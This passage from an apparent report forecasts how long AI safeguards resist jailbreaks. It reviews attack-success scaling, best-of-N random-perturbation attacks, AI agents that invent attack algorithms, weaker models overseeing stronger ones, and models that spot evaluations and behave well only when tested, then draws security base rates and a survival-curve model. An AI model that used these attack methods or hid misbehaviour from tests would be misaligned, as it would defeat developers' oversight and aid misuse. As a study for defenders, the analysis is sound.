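The slope *k* measures how strongly the attack success rate depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. The intercept *b* sets the success rate when the two are equally capable, so *b* is lower for a well-guarded target.

Panfilov and colleagues used a median line with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79 for their forecasts. Suppose an attacker scores 0.60 and its target scores 0.80. Their logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The line gives a logit of 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, which is a success rate of about 8%.

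The same line produces two forecasts that seem to contradict each other. In one, a person's ability stays the same while developers release stronger models. Panfilov and colleagues assume that this person would score 0.898. In the other, attackers get stronger AI tools to use against a model already on sale. The target and AI attacker scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Attacker | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
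|---|---|---|
| Person, 0.898 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Person, 0.898 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Person, 0.898 | 0.95 | 11% |
| AI model, 0.60 | 0.80 | 8% |
| AI model, 0.80 | 0.80 | 31% |
| AI model, 0.90 | 0.80 | 65% |

The human attacker becomes less effective with each new target, but new AI attackers make the model that scores 0.80 progressively easier to break. A safeguard's shelf life starts at deployment, so it depends mostly on the second effect. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest systems already on sale whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

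The forecast for human attackers is less convincing because it assumes that they learn nothing new and work without AI. Professional red-teamers keep learning and use AI, and in April 2026 they could still break GPT-5.5 quickly.

### Using the slope without the intercept

The intercept differs so much between targets that the median line is a poor guide to any particular model. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each of 27 targets, and 22 of them had a higher intercept than −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, these lines predict a success rate of 2% for Llama-2-7B, 67% for o3 and 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The attackers succeeded more often on a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, although the curves had the same shape.

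A forecaster who has a red-team result for the model can start from that result and use only the slope, *k*. A change in the gap multiplies the odds of success by *e* raised to the power of *k* times that change. Suppose the best available attacker scores 0.60 today and succeeds 5% of the time, and a new open model will score 0.80, which changes the gap by 0.98. With the median slope, the odds rise about 5.5 times, and the success rate goes from 5% to 22%. With o3's slope of 1.01, the odds rise 2.7 times, and the success rate goes to 12%.

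These figures are rough. The fitted line accounted for about 80% of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.8) for several Qwen models, but only about 30% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forecasters also need to know what happens when an attacker catches up with models like these two, and the study has no data on that because every attacker in it was weaker than both.

The exam will also become less useful as models approach a perfect score. On the logit scale, going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a bigger step than going from 0.50 to 0.60. With the median slope, a one-point error at the top of the scale would change the predicted odds more than threefold, and a few badly written questions could cause such an error.

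The curve also assumes that attackers keep using the same methods. TAP was the best of the four overall, and stronger methods let an attacker succeed against a more capable target. Someone could train a fairly weak model specifically to write jailbreaks, and its exam score would understate the danger.

### Why contest data show almost no relation

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between how capable models are and how well they resist attack. When it compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rate of a set of attacks, R² was 0.097. Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relation, with an R² of 0.83 for the curve relating a target model's exam score to the highest attack success rate against it.

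The institute's data come from a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 leading models, and more than 60,000 attempts worked. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Most agents broke nearly every tested rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

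Part of the difference comes from the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues had no attacker above 0.62, so many of their targets were on the steep part of the curve, where a little more ability makes a model much harder to break. The people in the contest were probably better at deception than the models they faced, and a somewhat more capable target gains little against attackers who are well ahead. The replayed attacks were also fixed, so their success depended partly on whether a developer had already trained its model against similar tricks.

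The targets also differed. A sample that runs from very small models to o3 covers such a wide range of ability that even a moderate effect is easy to see. The contest included only leading models, which are much closer in ability. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and does better on benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. The models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar abilities but differed considerably in how well they resisted attacks.

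The remaining factor is the developers' spending on safety, which the institute considers the main reason some safeguards are stronger than others. The other study also found evidence for this, but its 0.83 figure leaves that evidence out because Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B had apparently been through adversarial training. Excluding these models makes the effect of capability easier to measure, but it also removes the clearest examples of the effect of heavy safety training.

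A newer contest had similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The model's family and training method mattered more than its capability.

Both sets of results can be right. The capability gap is a reasonable way to estimate how much protection a particular model will lose as attackers' tools improve. It is a bad way to compare models from different developers, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that next year's model will be better protected just because it will be more capable.

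### Computing power spent on attack and defence

A developer can respond to stronger attackers by doing more adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection the extra computing power for this training provides. They used models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Their attacks add a short string of words or word fragments to the input to make the model give the wrong answer.

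Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. When models had to judge whether a film review was positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But when they had to identify spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller.

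Adversarial training helped quickly. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. But attackers could make up the lost ground for less than the defender had spent. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the developer trains for longer. For a model of a given size, the relation is roughly

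attack compute ∝ (training compute)^*s*,

and *s* was below 1 for every size they studied. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

As the models got larger, the attackers' advantage shrank. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually cost more than defending it. This is a reason for optimism about the long run, but it extrapolates from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the evidence on adversarial training comes from classifiers, not from chatbots that refuse requests. Developers do use classifiers as safeguards, so the result is still relevant to those safeguards. The comparison also doesn't show who would run out of money first, since the developer pays for training once while the attacker in this study paid again for every input.

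Attackers can also use attacks that the developer didn't train against. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of a prompt. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the researchers moved the string slightly earlier, but no model of any size resisted reliably when they moved it to the beginning.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker with no clever method can keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to harmful requests, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. The model is now old, so these percentages don't describe current models, but the way success grows with attempts may still be useful.

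If *S* is the share of requests that the model has answered at least once after *N* attempts, Hughes and colleagues found that

−ln(*S*) = *CN*^(−*d*),

where *C* and *d* are constants for each model. This is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −ln(*S*) by the same proportion. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has *C* = 3.2 and *d* = 0.28. It predicts that the model would answer 62% of requests within 1,000 attempts and 88% within 100,000.

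The researchers tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result after several thousand more, up to 10,000 for text. Across text, images and audio, the predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The average success rate rises more slowly as attempts increase because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose one request works on 10% of attempts and another on 0.01%. After 100 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly have an answer to the first, but will have only a 1% chance of an answer to the second. After 10,000 attempts, that chance is 63%. An average over all requests mixes these cases and could badly mislead someone who needs to know when an attacker will get one specific, well-protected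 answer.

Recent work disputes how regular the pattern is. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Earlier researchers had seen success speed up after very many attempts, which the paper argues could result from testing too few requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count only if they differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it a thousand times is no better than sending it once. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

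Testers can probably extrapolate safely to about ten times as many attempts as they made, since Hughes and colleagues checked that range. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million would be a guess, and on a hosted model the developer might well close the attacker's account before they made that many.

### Longer reasoning by the defender

Many models can now reason at length before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice a trick. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which more reasoning by the defending model lowered the attack success rate. In the 2025 contest, however, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly harder to attack, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help unless the model uses it to look for attacks.

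Cisco found that Grok 4.1 Fast resisted attacks much better with its reasoning mode on, which suggests that reasoning can substantially improve some models' defences. A forecaster should therefore count this benefit only for models that have been tested with the amount of reasoning customers will actually get. A business that reduces reasoning to save money may also weaken its protection.

### AI agents that design attacks

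*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent attack methods, whereas the models in the study by Panfilov and colleagues wrote jailbreaks with methods that people had invented. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack algorithms and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it on a fixed computing budget and studied the result.

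One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that works as a filter. The best published algorithm got 48% of a set of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons past the filter, and the agent's best algorithm got 80% past. In a second experiment, the agent practised forcing three small, unrelated models to produce random text. The best resulting algorithm then succeeded in 100% of prompt injection attempts against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

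Agents in 2026 were useful attack researchers, but they still depended heavily on human work. The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined and tuned ideas from the library, and did much worse without it. Published attack research therefore makes these agents stronger, even when the attack in each paper no longer works well by itself. *Claudini* also cites an earlier benchmark in which the best agents broke 75% of defences written as exercises, but only 21% of defences from real research.

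These algorithms also need the target's parameters, so only the developer can run them directly on a closed model. This kind of automation may therefore help defenders of closed models more than attackers, provided developers use it before launch. *Claudini* argues that it should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. Attackers have the advantage with open-weight models because they can run the same search on their own copy.

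Boundary point jailbreaking, the automated technique from UK AISI, doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but people spent months developing it. If agents learn to do that kind of research, the time from a new defence to the first strong attack on it could shrink from months to days. Nobody has shown this yet for a leading commercial system. The possibility is still a good reason to give less weight to red-team results from testers who didn't use the best agents available, and to expect those results to go out of date faster than similar ones did in 2024.

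### How useful a jailbroken model is

Stronger models can also make each jailbreak more useful to an attacker. Jailbreaks that disguise a request in complicated ways tend to make a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for Anthropic by giving five Claude models multiple-choice science questions under 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible.

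Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks used. A weak model often fails to decode the question, while a strong one decodes it and has enough capacity left to answer well. Boundary point jailbreaking leaves the question unchanged and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

Risk can therefore grow even as the attack success rate falls. Suppose attackers get past an old model on 10% of attempts and past its successor on 8%. If the old model keeps 67% of its accuracy when jailbroken and the new one keeps 92%, attackers get more out of the new model, even before counting its greater knowledge. Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long projects. In an early test on one such project, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards fell by 40% on average under a smaller set of jailbreaks. Developers can't rely on that loss lasting, and Zhu and colleagues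 advise against any safety argument that depends on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable.

### Supervision and behavioural tests

Some safeguards use one AI model to supervise another, and these may also weaken as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) used games between models to estimate how often weaker models could oversee a stronger one, measuring ability on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger model led by 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding deliberate flaws in code. Researchers also stage situations to test whether a model misbehaves, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes tell these tests from real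 use, and that recent models suspect more often that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass and then misbehave in use. If each new version passes more easily than the last, the developer therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the models have become safer or better at recognising tests.

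## Lifetimes of protections in computer security

Researchers have only a few years of data on AI safeguards, but decades of data on older contests between attackers and defenders. Forecasters can take base rates from these contests, meaning records of how long similar protections lasted. But the published figures measure different periods. Some are counted from when a product goes on sale and others from when an attacker finds a way into it, so forecasters have to check what each figure measures before using it.

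### Secret software flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that has no public fix. Governments and criminals collect such flaws and write exploits for them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. They measured the time between the group discovering a flaw and the flaw becoming public.

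Among the 127 exploits with suitable data, the median life was 5.07 years and the mean was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate to estimate the mean lifetime. They assumed a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something that has survived so far will fail. A mean of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of the surviving exploits die each year. At that rate, 20% would have died in the first year and a half, but the real exploits died a little faster during that period.

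Ablon and Bogart also write that any given exploit will live between 5.39 and 8.84 years, with 95% confidence. That range can only describe the uncertainty in the average lifetime, because by their own figures at least half of exploits have lifetimes outside it.

They warn that their results apply only to similar collections, because all the data came from one group. Other people may have known about some of the flaws they counted as secret and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the related criticism that the study measures how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mostly want to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

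The choice of time window can also make rediscovery look rare or common. Outsiders had found and disclosed a median of 0.87% of the group's flaws over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, but 40% over the full 14 years.

### The quiet period after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the time from a product's release to the first public report of an exploitable flaw, which is closer to how long a safeguard stays effective. It covered 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows and Firefox, from 1999 to 2007. The median time was 110 days, but individual releases ranged from one day to over three years.

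"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" found that in 62% of software releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, a pattern it calls the honeymoon effect. The researchers had expected the first flaw to appear quickly, because a new product still has all its easy mistakes. If flaws appeared at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time, so the effect is real but moderate.

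Clark and colleagues think the main reason is that attackers need time to become familiar with a product. Of the first flaws reported, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unreported for at least one release. Attackers who already knew the old code seem to have had an advantage, since the honeymoon was shorter when the first flaw came from old code.

The size of the effect is less certain. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 over all releases, but 1.23 for open-source software and 1.48 for closed-source software. An overall median should normally fall between the medians of its two parts. When the researchers include flaws already known before the new version came out, the median ratio falls to 1.0, which indicates no effect, and the median quiet period falls to 83 days.

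AI models can inherit weaknesses in the same way, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A forecaster should therefore try the old jailbreaks on a new model before assuming it will have any quiet period.

### Whether old code grows safer

If a program contains a limited number of flaws and its developers fix each one that people report, reports should become less frequent. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla couldn't rule out that the rate of reports stays constant for years, which would mean that fixing the flaws does little to improve the software.

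Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

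The decline was slow, since people took 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws that came to light during the study. By the end, they had found about 68% of all the original flaws, according to an estimate from a statistical model. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could have come from researchers losing interest in old code.

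*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The number of flaws per line of code fell in both products, although new code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox.

The 477-day figure is about half the earlier OpenBSD figure, partly because the two teams dated flaws differently. When it was unclear which version had introduced a flaw, Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date, while Shi and colleagues used the latest for their main results. Switching to the earliest date moved 306 Firefox flaws from under a year old to over a year old.

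AI has since found flaws that these people missed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw dates from around 1999, so it was in the code for most of the first study and went unnoticed through another two decades of review. A long period without a reported flaw therefore shows only that the people looking at the time didn't find one.

This record is most useful for isolation systems such as CaMeL, because they rely on ordinary code for protection, and that code can become safer with age if developers don't keep adding to it. It is a poor guide to classifiers, because attackers can keep rewording a request.

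### From disclosure to exploitation

Once a flaw becomes public, defenders need to install a fix before attackers use it. Figures for how long they have appear to conflict. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack, down from 120 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* cites a figure of five days from another company, Rapid7. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean at about minus seven days, because attackers often exploit a flaw before its maker has released a fix. The same measure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

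The numbers differ because the companies time different events in different sets of flaws.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Publication of the flaw | First evidence of an attack | Median 120 days | Median 80 days |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Publication of the flaw | Entry in the US government's list of exploited flaws | Median 8.5 days | Median 5 days |
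| Google Cloud | Release of a fix | First attack | Mean 63 days | Mean −7 days |

All three measures have fallen, but they exclude the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its records, equal to about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that time. Treating "80 days" as the expected life of an unpatched system is therefore too pessimistic for most flaws, and too optimistic for the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication.

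Rapid7 attributes the faster attacks to AI and automation. Garrity is more sceptical. The number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general.

So far, AI seems to have increased the number of known flaws much more than the number that attackers use soon after publication. But these data end in June 2026, and attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so the data are weak evidence about models released since then.

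Attackers can usually start using a jailbreak faster than a software flaw. The BUSBY group needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while somebody who finds a jailbreak on a forum may only have to paste it. A jailbreak could therefore be misused within minutes of being published.

### Cryptography and planned ageing

Cryptographers have long planned for their protections to weaken with age. In 2001, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, which calculates the key length needed to stay safe until a given year. Their starting point was DES, an American standard with 56-bit keys, which they assumed was good enough for business use until 1982. They also assumed that the computing power an attacker can buy for a dollar doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years.

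Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so each doubling of the attacker's resources requires one more bit. For year *y*, the minimum length is

56 + (*y* − 1982)/1.5 + (*y* − 1982)/10.

For 2020 this gives 85.1, which rounds up to 86 bits. A document encrypted in 2001 that had to stay secret until 2020 would have needed an 86-bit key, because an attacker could copy it immediately and wait for faster computers.

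RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric keys, because attackers can factor a large number far faster than they can try every key of the same length. Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that factoring methods would keep improving, and recommended 1,881-bit RSA keys for 2020. The largest RSA number publicly factored by the end of that year had 829 bits, so their recommendation left a wide safety margin.

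The formula worked for cryptography because the best attacks were known and the work they required fell fairly smoothly. Nobody has a similar formula for jailbreaks, where one new idea can cut the work from weeks to minutes. Cryptography has such surprises too, for example with the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It stops protecting digital signatures when somebody can produce a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in its core in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced full collisions in 2004. In 2008 researchers used an MD5 collision to forge a credential that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website.

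SHA-1 followed a similar course more slowly. The US government published it in 1995, Wang and colleagues described a theoretical attack in 2005, and researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced the first collision in 2017. The first collision therefore came 12 years after publication for MD5 and 22 years after publication for SHA-1, or 8 and 12 years after the first serious public warning. Because both functions broke, their average would understate how long hash functions last in general.

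Users didn't always act on the warning, so a protection could remain in use long after it stopped being secure. In 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collisions, researchers discovered that spy software called Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft product.

### The 2026 results on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. This encryption relies on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers expect it to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A proof-checking program verified the proofs.

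The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The running time of such an algorithm might grow like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of the problem, instead of like 2^*n*. If *n* is 1,000 and the logarithm is in base 2, that is about 10^30 steps instead of about 10^301. But 10^30 steps would still be far too many to carry out, so an attack can be a major advance in theory without threatening any key in use.

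The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reached a similar judgement in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current US lattice-based standards. It expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

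MD5 and SHA-1 would suggest that 8 to 12 years might pass between a warning like this and a practical attack.

Relying on that figure here would be unwise because it comes from a time when people did all the mathematics. An AI model found this attack, and developers can use many copies of such a model to improve the attack. However, an attacker would also need a large quantum computer, which better mathematics would not provide.

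Forecasters who count only published attacks may also get an incomplete picture. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that Anthropic's work was separate from some unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch that same week, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. It works only while people are better than machines at the skill it tests. Luis von Ahn and colleagues accepted this in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), arguing that a broken CAPTCHA would at least mean that somebody had solved a hard problem in AI.

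In the same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed 92% of the tests of a type that Yahoo used. By 2014, Google researchers had a system that read the hardest category of Google's own distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Websites switched to asking users to pick out photographs of buses or traffic lights. In 2024, researchers in Zurich reported a program that solved all of Google's tests of this kind.

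Each new kind of CAPTCHA lasted until machines learned the skill it tested, and many of the advances came from people who weren't trying to break CAPTCHAs.

Google, for example, built its system to read house numbers in street photographs. The best warning sign was therefore progress in general image recognition, not what attackers were doing.

Websites kept using CAPTCHAs after attackers found ways around them because getting around them still costs money. In 2010, Marti Motoyama and colleagues found services that hired people to solve CAPTCHAs for about a dollar per thousand. This price stops somebody who needs a million accounts and earns a hundredth of a cent from each, but not somebody who needs ten accounts for a fraud. An AI safeguard that makes misuse harder without preventing it will similarly deter people who need many answers more than people who need one.

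### Copy protection for games

Game publishers use copy protection that they expect to fail. Every buyer has a copy of the program, so attackers can study it in private for as long as they like. One person who removes the protection can then share the result with everybody. Publishers can still profit from delaying this, because many games earn much of their money soon after release.

William Volckmann estimated the size of this benefit in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*. Denuvo is a widely used form of copy protection. When attackers broke it in the first week, the publisher lost about 20% of the game's revenue on average. When it lasted at least 12 weeks, the loss was close to zero.

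A delay is worth more when the thing it protects loses value quickly. If a game's weekly sales halve every two weeks, protecting it for its first four weeks covers 75% of its lifetime sales. If a type of misuse would do the same amount of harm every week, a safeguard that blocks it for four weeks prevents only 8% of a year's harm, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

### Choosing the right comparison

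A forecaster can choose among these records in three steps:

1. **Check the clock.** It should start when the protection comes into use and stop when somebody breaks it. If it stops at a public report, the protection may have failed much earlier.
2. **Match how attackers find failures.** They may search for mistakes, buy more computing power, discover new mathematics or wait for machines to learn a skill. Each of these has its own pace and its own warning signs.
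3. **Match repair and practice.** As when sorting AI safeguards, ask whether the defender can repair the protection and whether attackers can practise in private.

The table applies the last two steps. The final column is a judgement about which AI safeguard each contest resembles most.

| Contest | How attackers find failures | Repairable? | Private practice? | Closest AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
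| New software release | Searching for mistakes | Yes | Usually | Software that isolates an AI agent from untrusted data |
| Old, maintained code | Searching for mistakes | Yes, and repairs usually last | Yes | The same software after years of use |
| Encryption | Computing power or new mathematics | Only for future messages | Yes | Encryption of a model's parameters |
| CAPTCHA | Machines learning the tested skill | Only by changing the test | Often | A filter that relies on attackers' tools being weak |
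| Game copy protection | Studying a private copy | Rarely for copies already sold | Yes | Tamper-resistant training in an open-weight model |

The record of defences against adversarial images is a closer match for a fixed language filter than anything in this table. A hosted classifier has no close match. The nearest is the 110-day quiet period, because developers also repair software after release. A universal jailbreak of the classifier could take longer than that, because software attackers can usually practise in private and a first reported flaw may be as minor as a narrow jailbreak. It could also be much quicker, because attackers now have AI tools that nobody had in 2007. A forecaster might start with a wide range around 110 days and give more weight to any direct test of the classifier than to that range.

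### Reading a flaw's lifetime as a defence's lifetime

In one study, zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, counted from when an attacker had already found a way in. The figure therefore doesn't show how long a good defence lasts, and a longer exploit lifetime is worse for the defender.

The mistake can reverse a forecast. A classifier like the safeguard in the earlier example lasts 60 days on average and takes 18 days to repair once the developer knows of a break. A forecaster who wrongly uses 6.9 years, or 2,521 days, as the time to a break would calculate that the classifier works 2,521/2,539, or 99%, of the time. If the 2,521 days are the time between a break and the developer learning of it, the classifier works only 60/2,599, or 2%, of the time.

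The true share for a hosted model would probably be well above 2%. Even if attackers keep a jailbreak secret, every use of it passes through the developer's servers, and the developer may replace the model within a year. But nobody has measured how long secret jailbreaks last, so a forecaster would need to estimate that separately rather than infer it from software flaws.

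## Building, testing and revising the forecast

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model on 1 January with a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and keeps retraining the classifier after release. The forecaster wants to know how long it will be until someone outside the company demonstrates a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets usable answers to at least 75% of a fixed set of requests.

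The model and the classifier are invented. The table lists everything the forecast assumes.

| Label | Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of work | Anthropic's 2025 bounty, which tested a different classifier |
| B | Attackers spend 185 hours a month, roughly one person working full time | A guess |
| C | The hazard rate doubles every 4 months, even with the developer's retraining | A guess |
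| D | An equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards arrives after 6 months | A guess, within the 2 to 10 months suggested for the lag |
| E | The open model's arrival doesn't change the chance of a break | A simplification |

### The survival curve

Assumptions A and B give 185/3,700, or 0.05 jailbreaks a month. This is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a safeguard still standing will fail. The survival curve, *S*(*t*), gives the chance that the classifier is still unbroken after *t* months. If the hazard stays at 5% a month,

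*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−0.05*t*).

The median life is ln 2/0.05 = 13.9 months, the point at which the curve reaches one half. It is longer than the ten months found by adding up 5% a month because each month's 5% applies only if the classifier has lasted until then.

Under assumption C the hazard grows. With *g* = ln 2/4, or about 0.173, the hazard after *t* months is 0.05*e*^(*gt*). Adding up the hazard from release to month *t* gives

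*S*(*t*) = exp(−(0.05/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)),

and the median falls to about 7.1 months.

| Months after release | Chance of being unbroken, constant hazard | Chance of being unbroken, growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 82% |
| 6 | 74% | 59% |
| 9 | 64% | 34% |
| 12 | 55% | 13% |

The two curves are close for the first three months, so a classifier's survival through that period is weak evidence about which one is right. They differ much more for a classifier that has already lasted six months. Its median remaining life is still 13.9 months if the hazard is constant, but only 3.5 months if the hazard grows.

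The spread around the median is also wide. Even if every assumption is correct, the classifier has a 10% chance of being broken within 1.8 months and a 10% chance of lasting more than 12.7 months.

Under assumption D, the shelf life ends when the open model arrives after six months, if the classifier hasn't already failed. The classifier has a 59% chance of lasting that long. On average it would provide 4.9 months of protection, which is the area under the survival curve up to six months.

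Nobody will know the open model's arrival date so precisely. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2 and 10 months, the chance that the classifier still works when it arrives hardly changes, at 58%. But the median time until either the classifier fails or the open model arrives falls from 6 months to 4.4. Assumption E probably makes even 4.4 months too optimistic, because attackers can use a stronger open model to write jailbreaks.

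### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the open model.

| Change | Median time to a break | Chance of lasting 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 months | 59% |
| Half the starting hazard | 10.1 months | 77% |
| Twice the starting hazard | 4.6 months | 35% |
| Hazard doubles every 2 months | 5.1 months | 36% |
| Hazard doubles every 8 months | 9.1 months | 67% |
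| Hazard never grows | 13.9 months | 74% |
| One jailbreak per 780 hours | 2.4 months | 8% |
| One jailbreak per 72,000 hours | 22 months | 97% |
| Ten full-time attackers | 1.2 months | under 1% |

Doubling the starting hazard shortens the median by about as much as doubling the hazard's growth rate, but the starting hazard matters more in practice because it is much less certain. The statistical limits on the bounty's result, one per 780 hours and one per 72,000 hours, differ by a factor of more than 90. The estimate of attackers' working hours could easily be wrong by a factor of ten as well.

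A developer with money for one more study should therefore probably spend it on red-teaming this classifier. If testers worked another 3,700 hours and found no jailbreaks, the combined estimate would be one jailbreak per 7,400 hours. That would halve the starting hazard and raise the median to 10.1 months.

The open model's date matters most when the classifier is strong. At one jailbreak per 72,000 hours, the classifier will almost certainly outlast the six months, so the forecast depends almost entirely on when the open model arrives. With ten full-time attackers, the classifier will probably fail long before then.

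Forecasters may get a better starting hazard from the same developer's previous model than from another company's classifier. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the two companies' newer models. But the previous model can mislead too. An expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although random search found more jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

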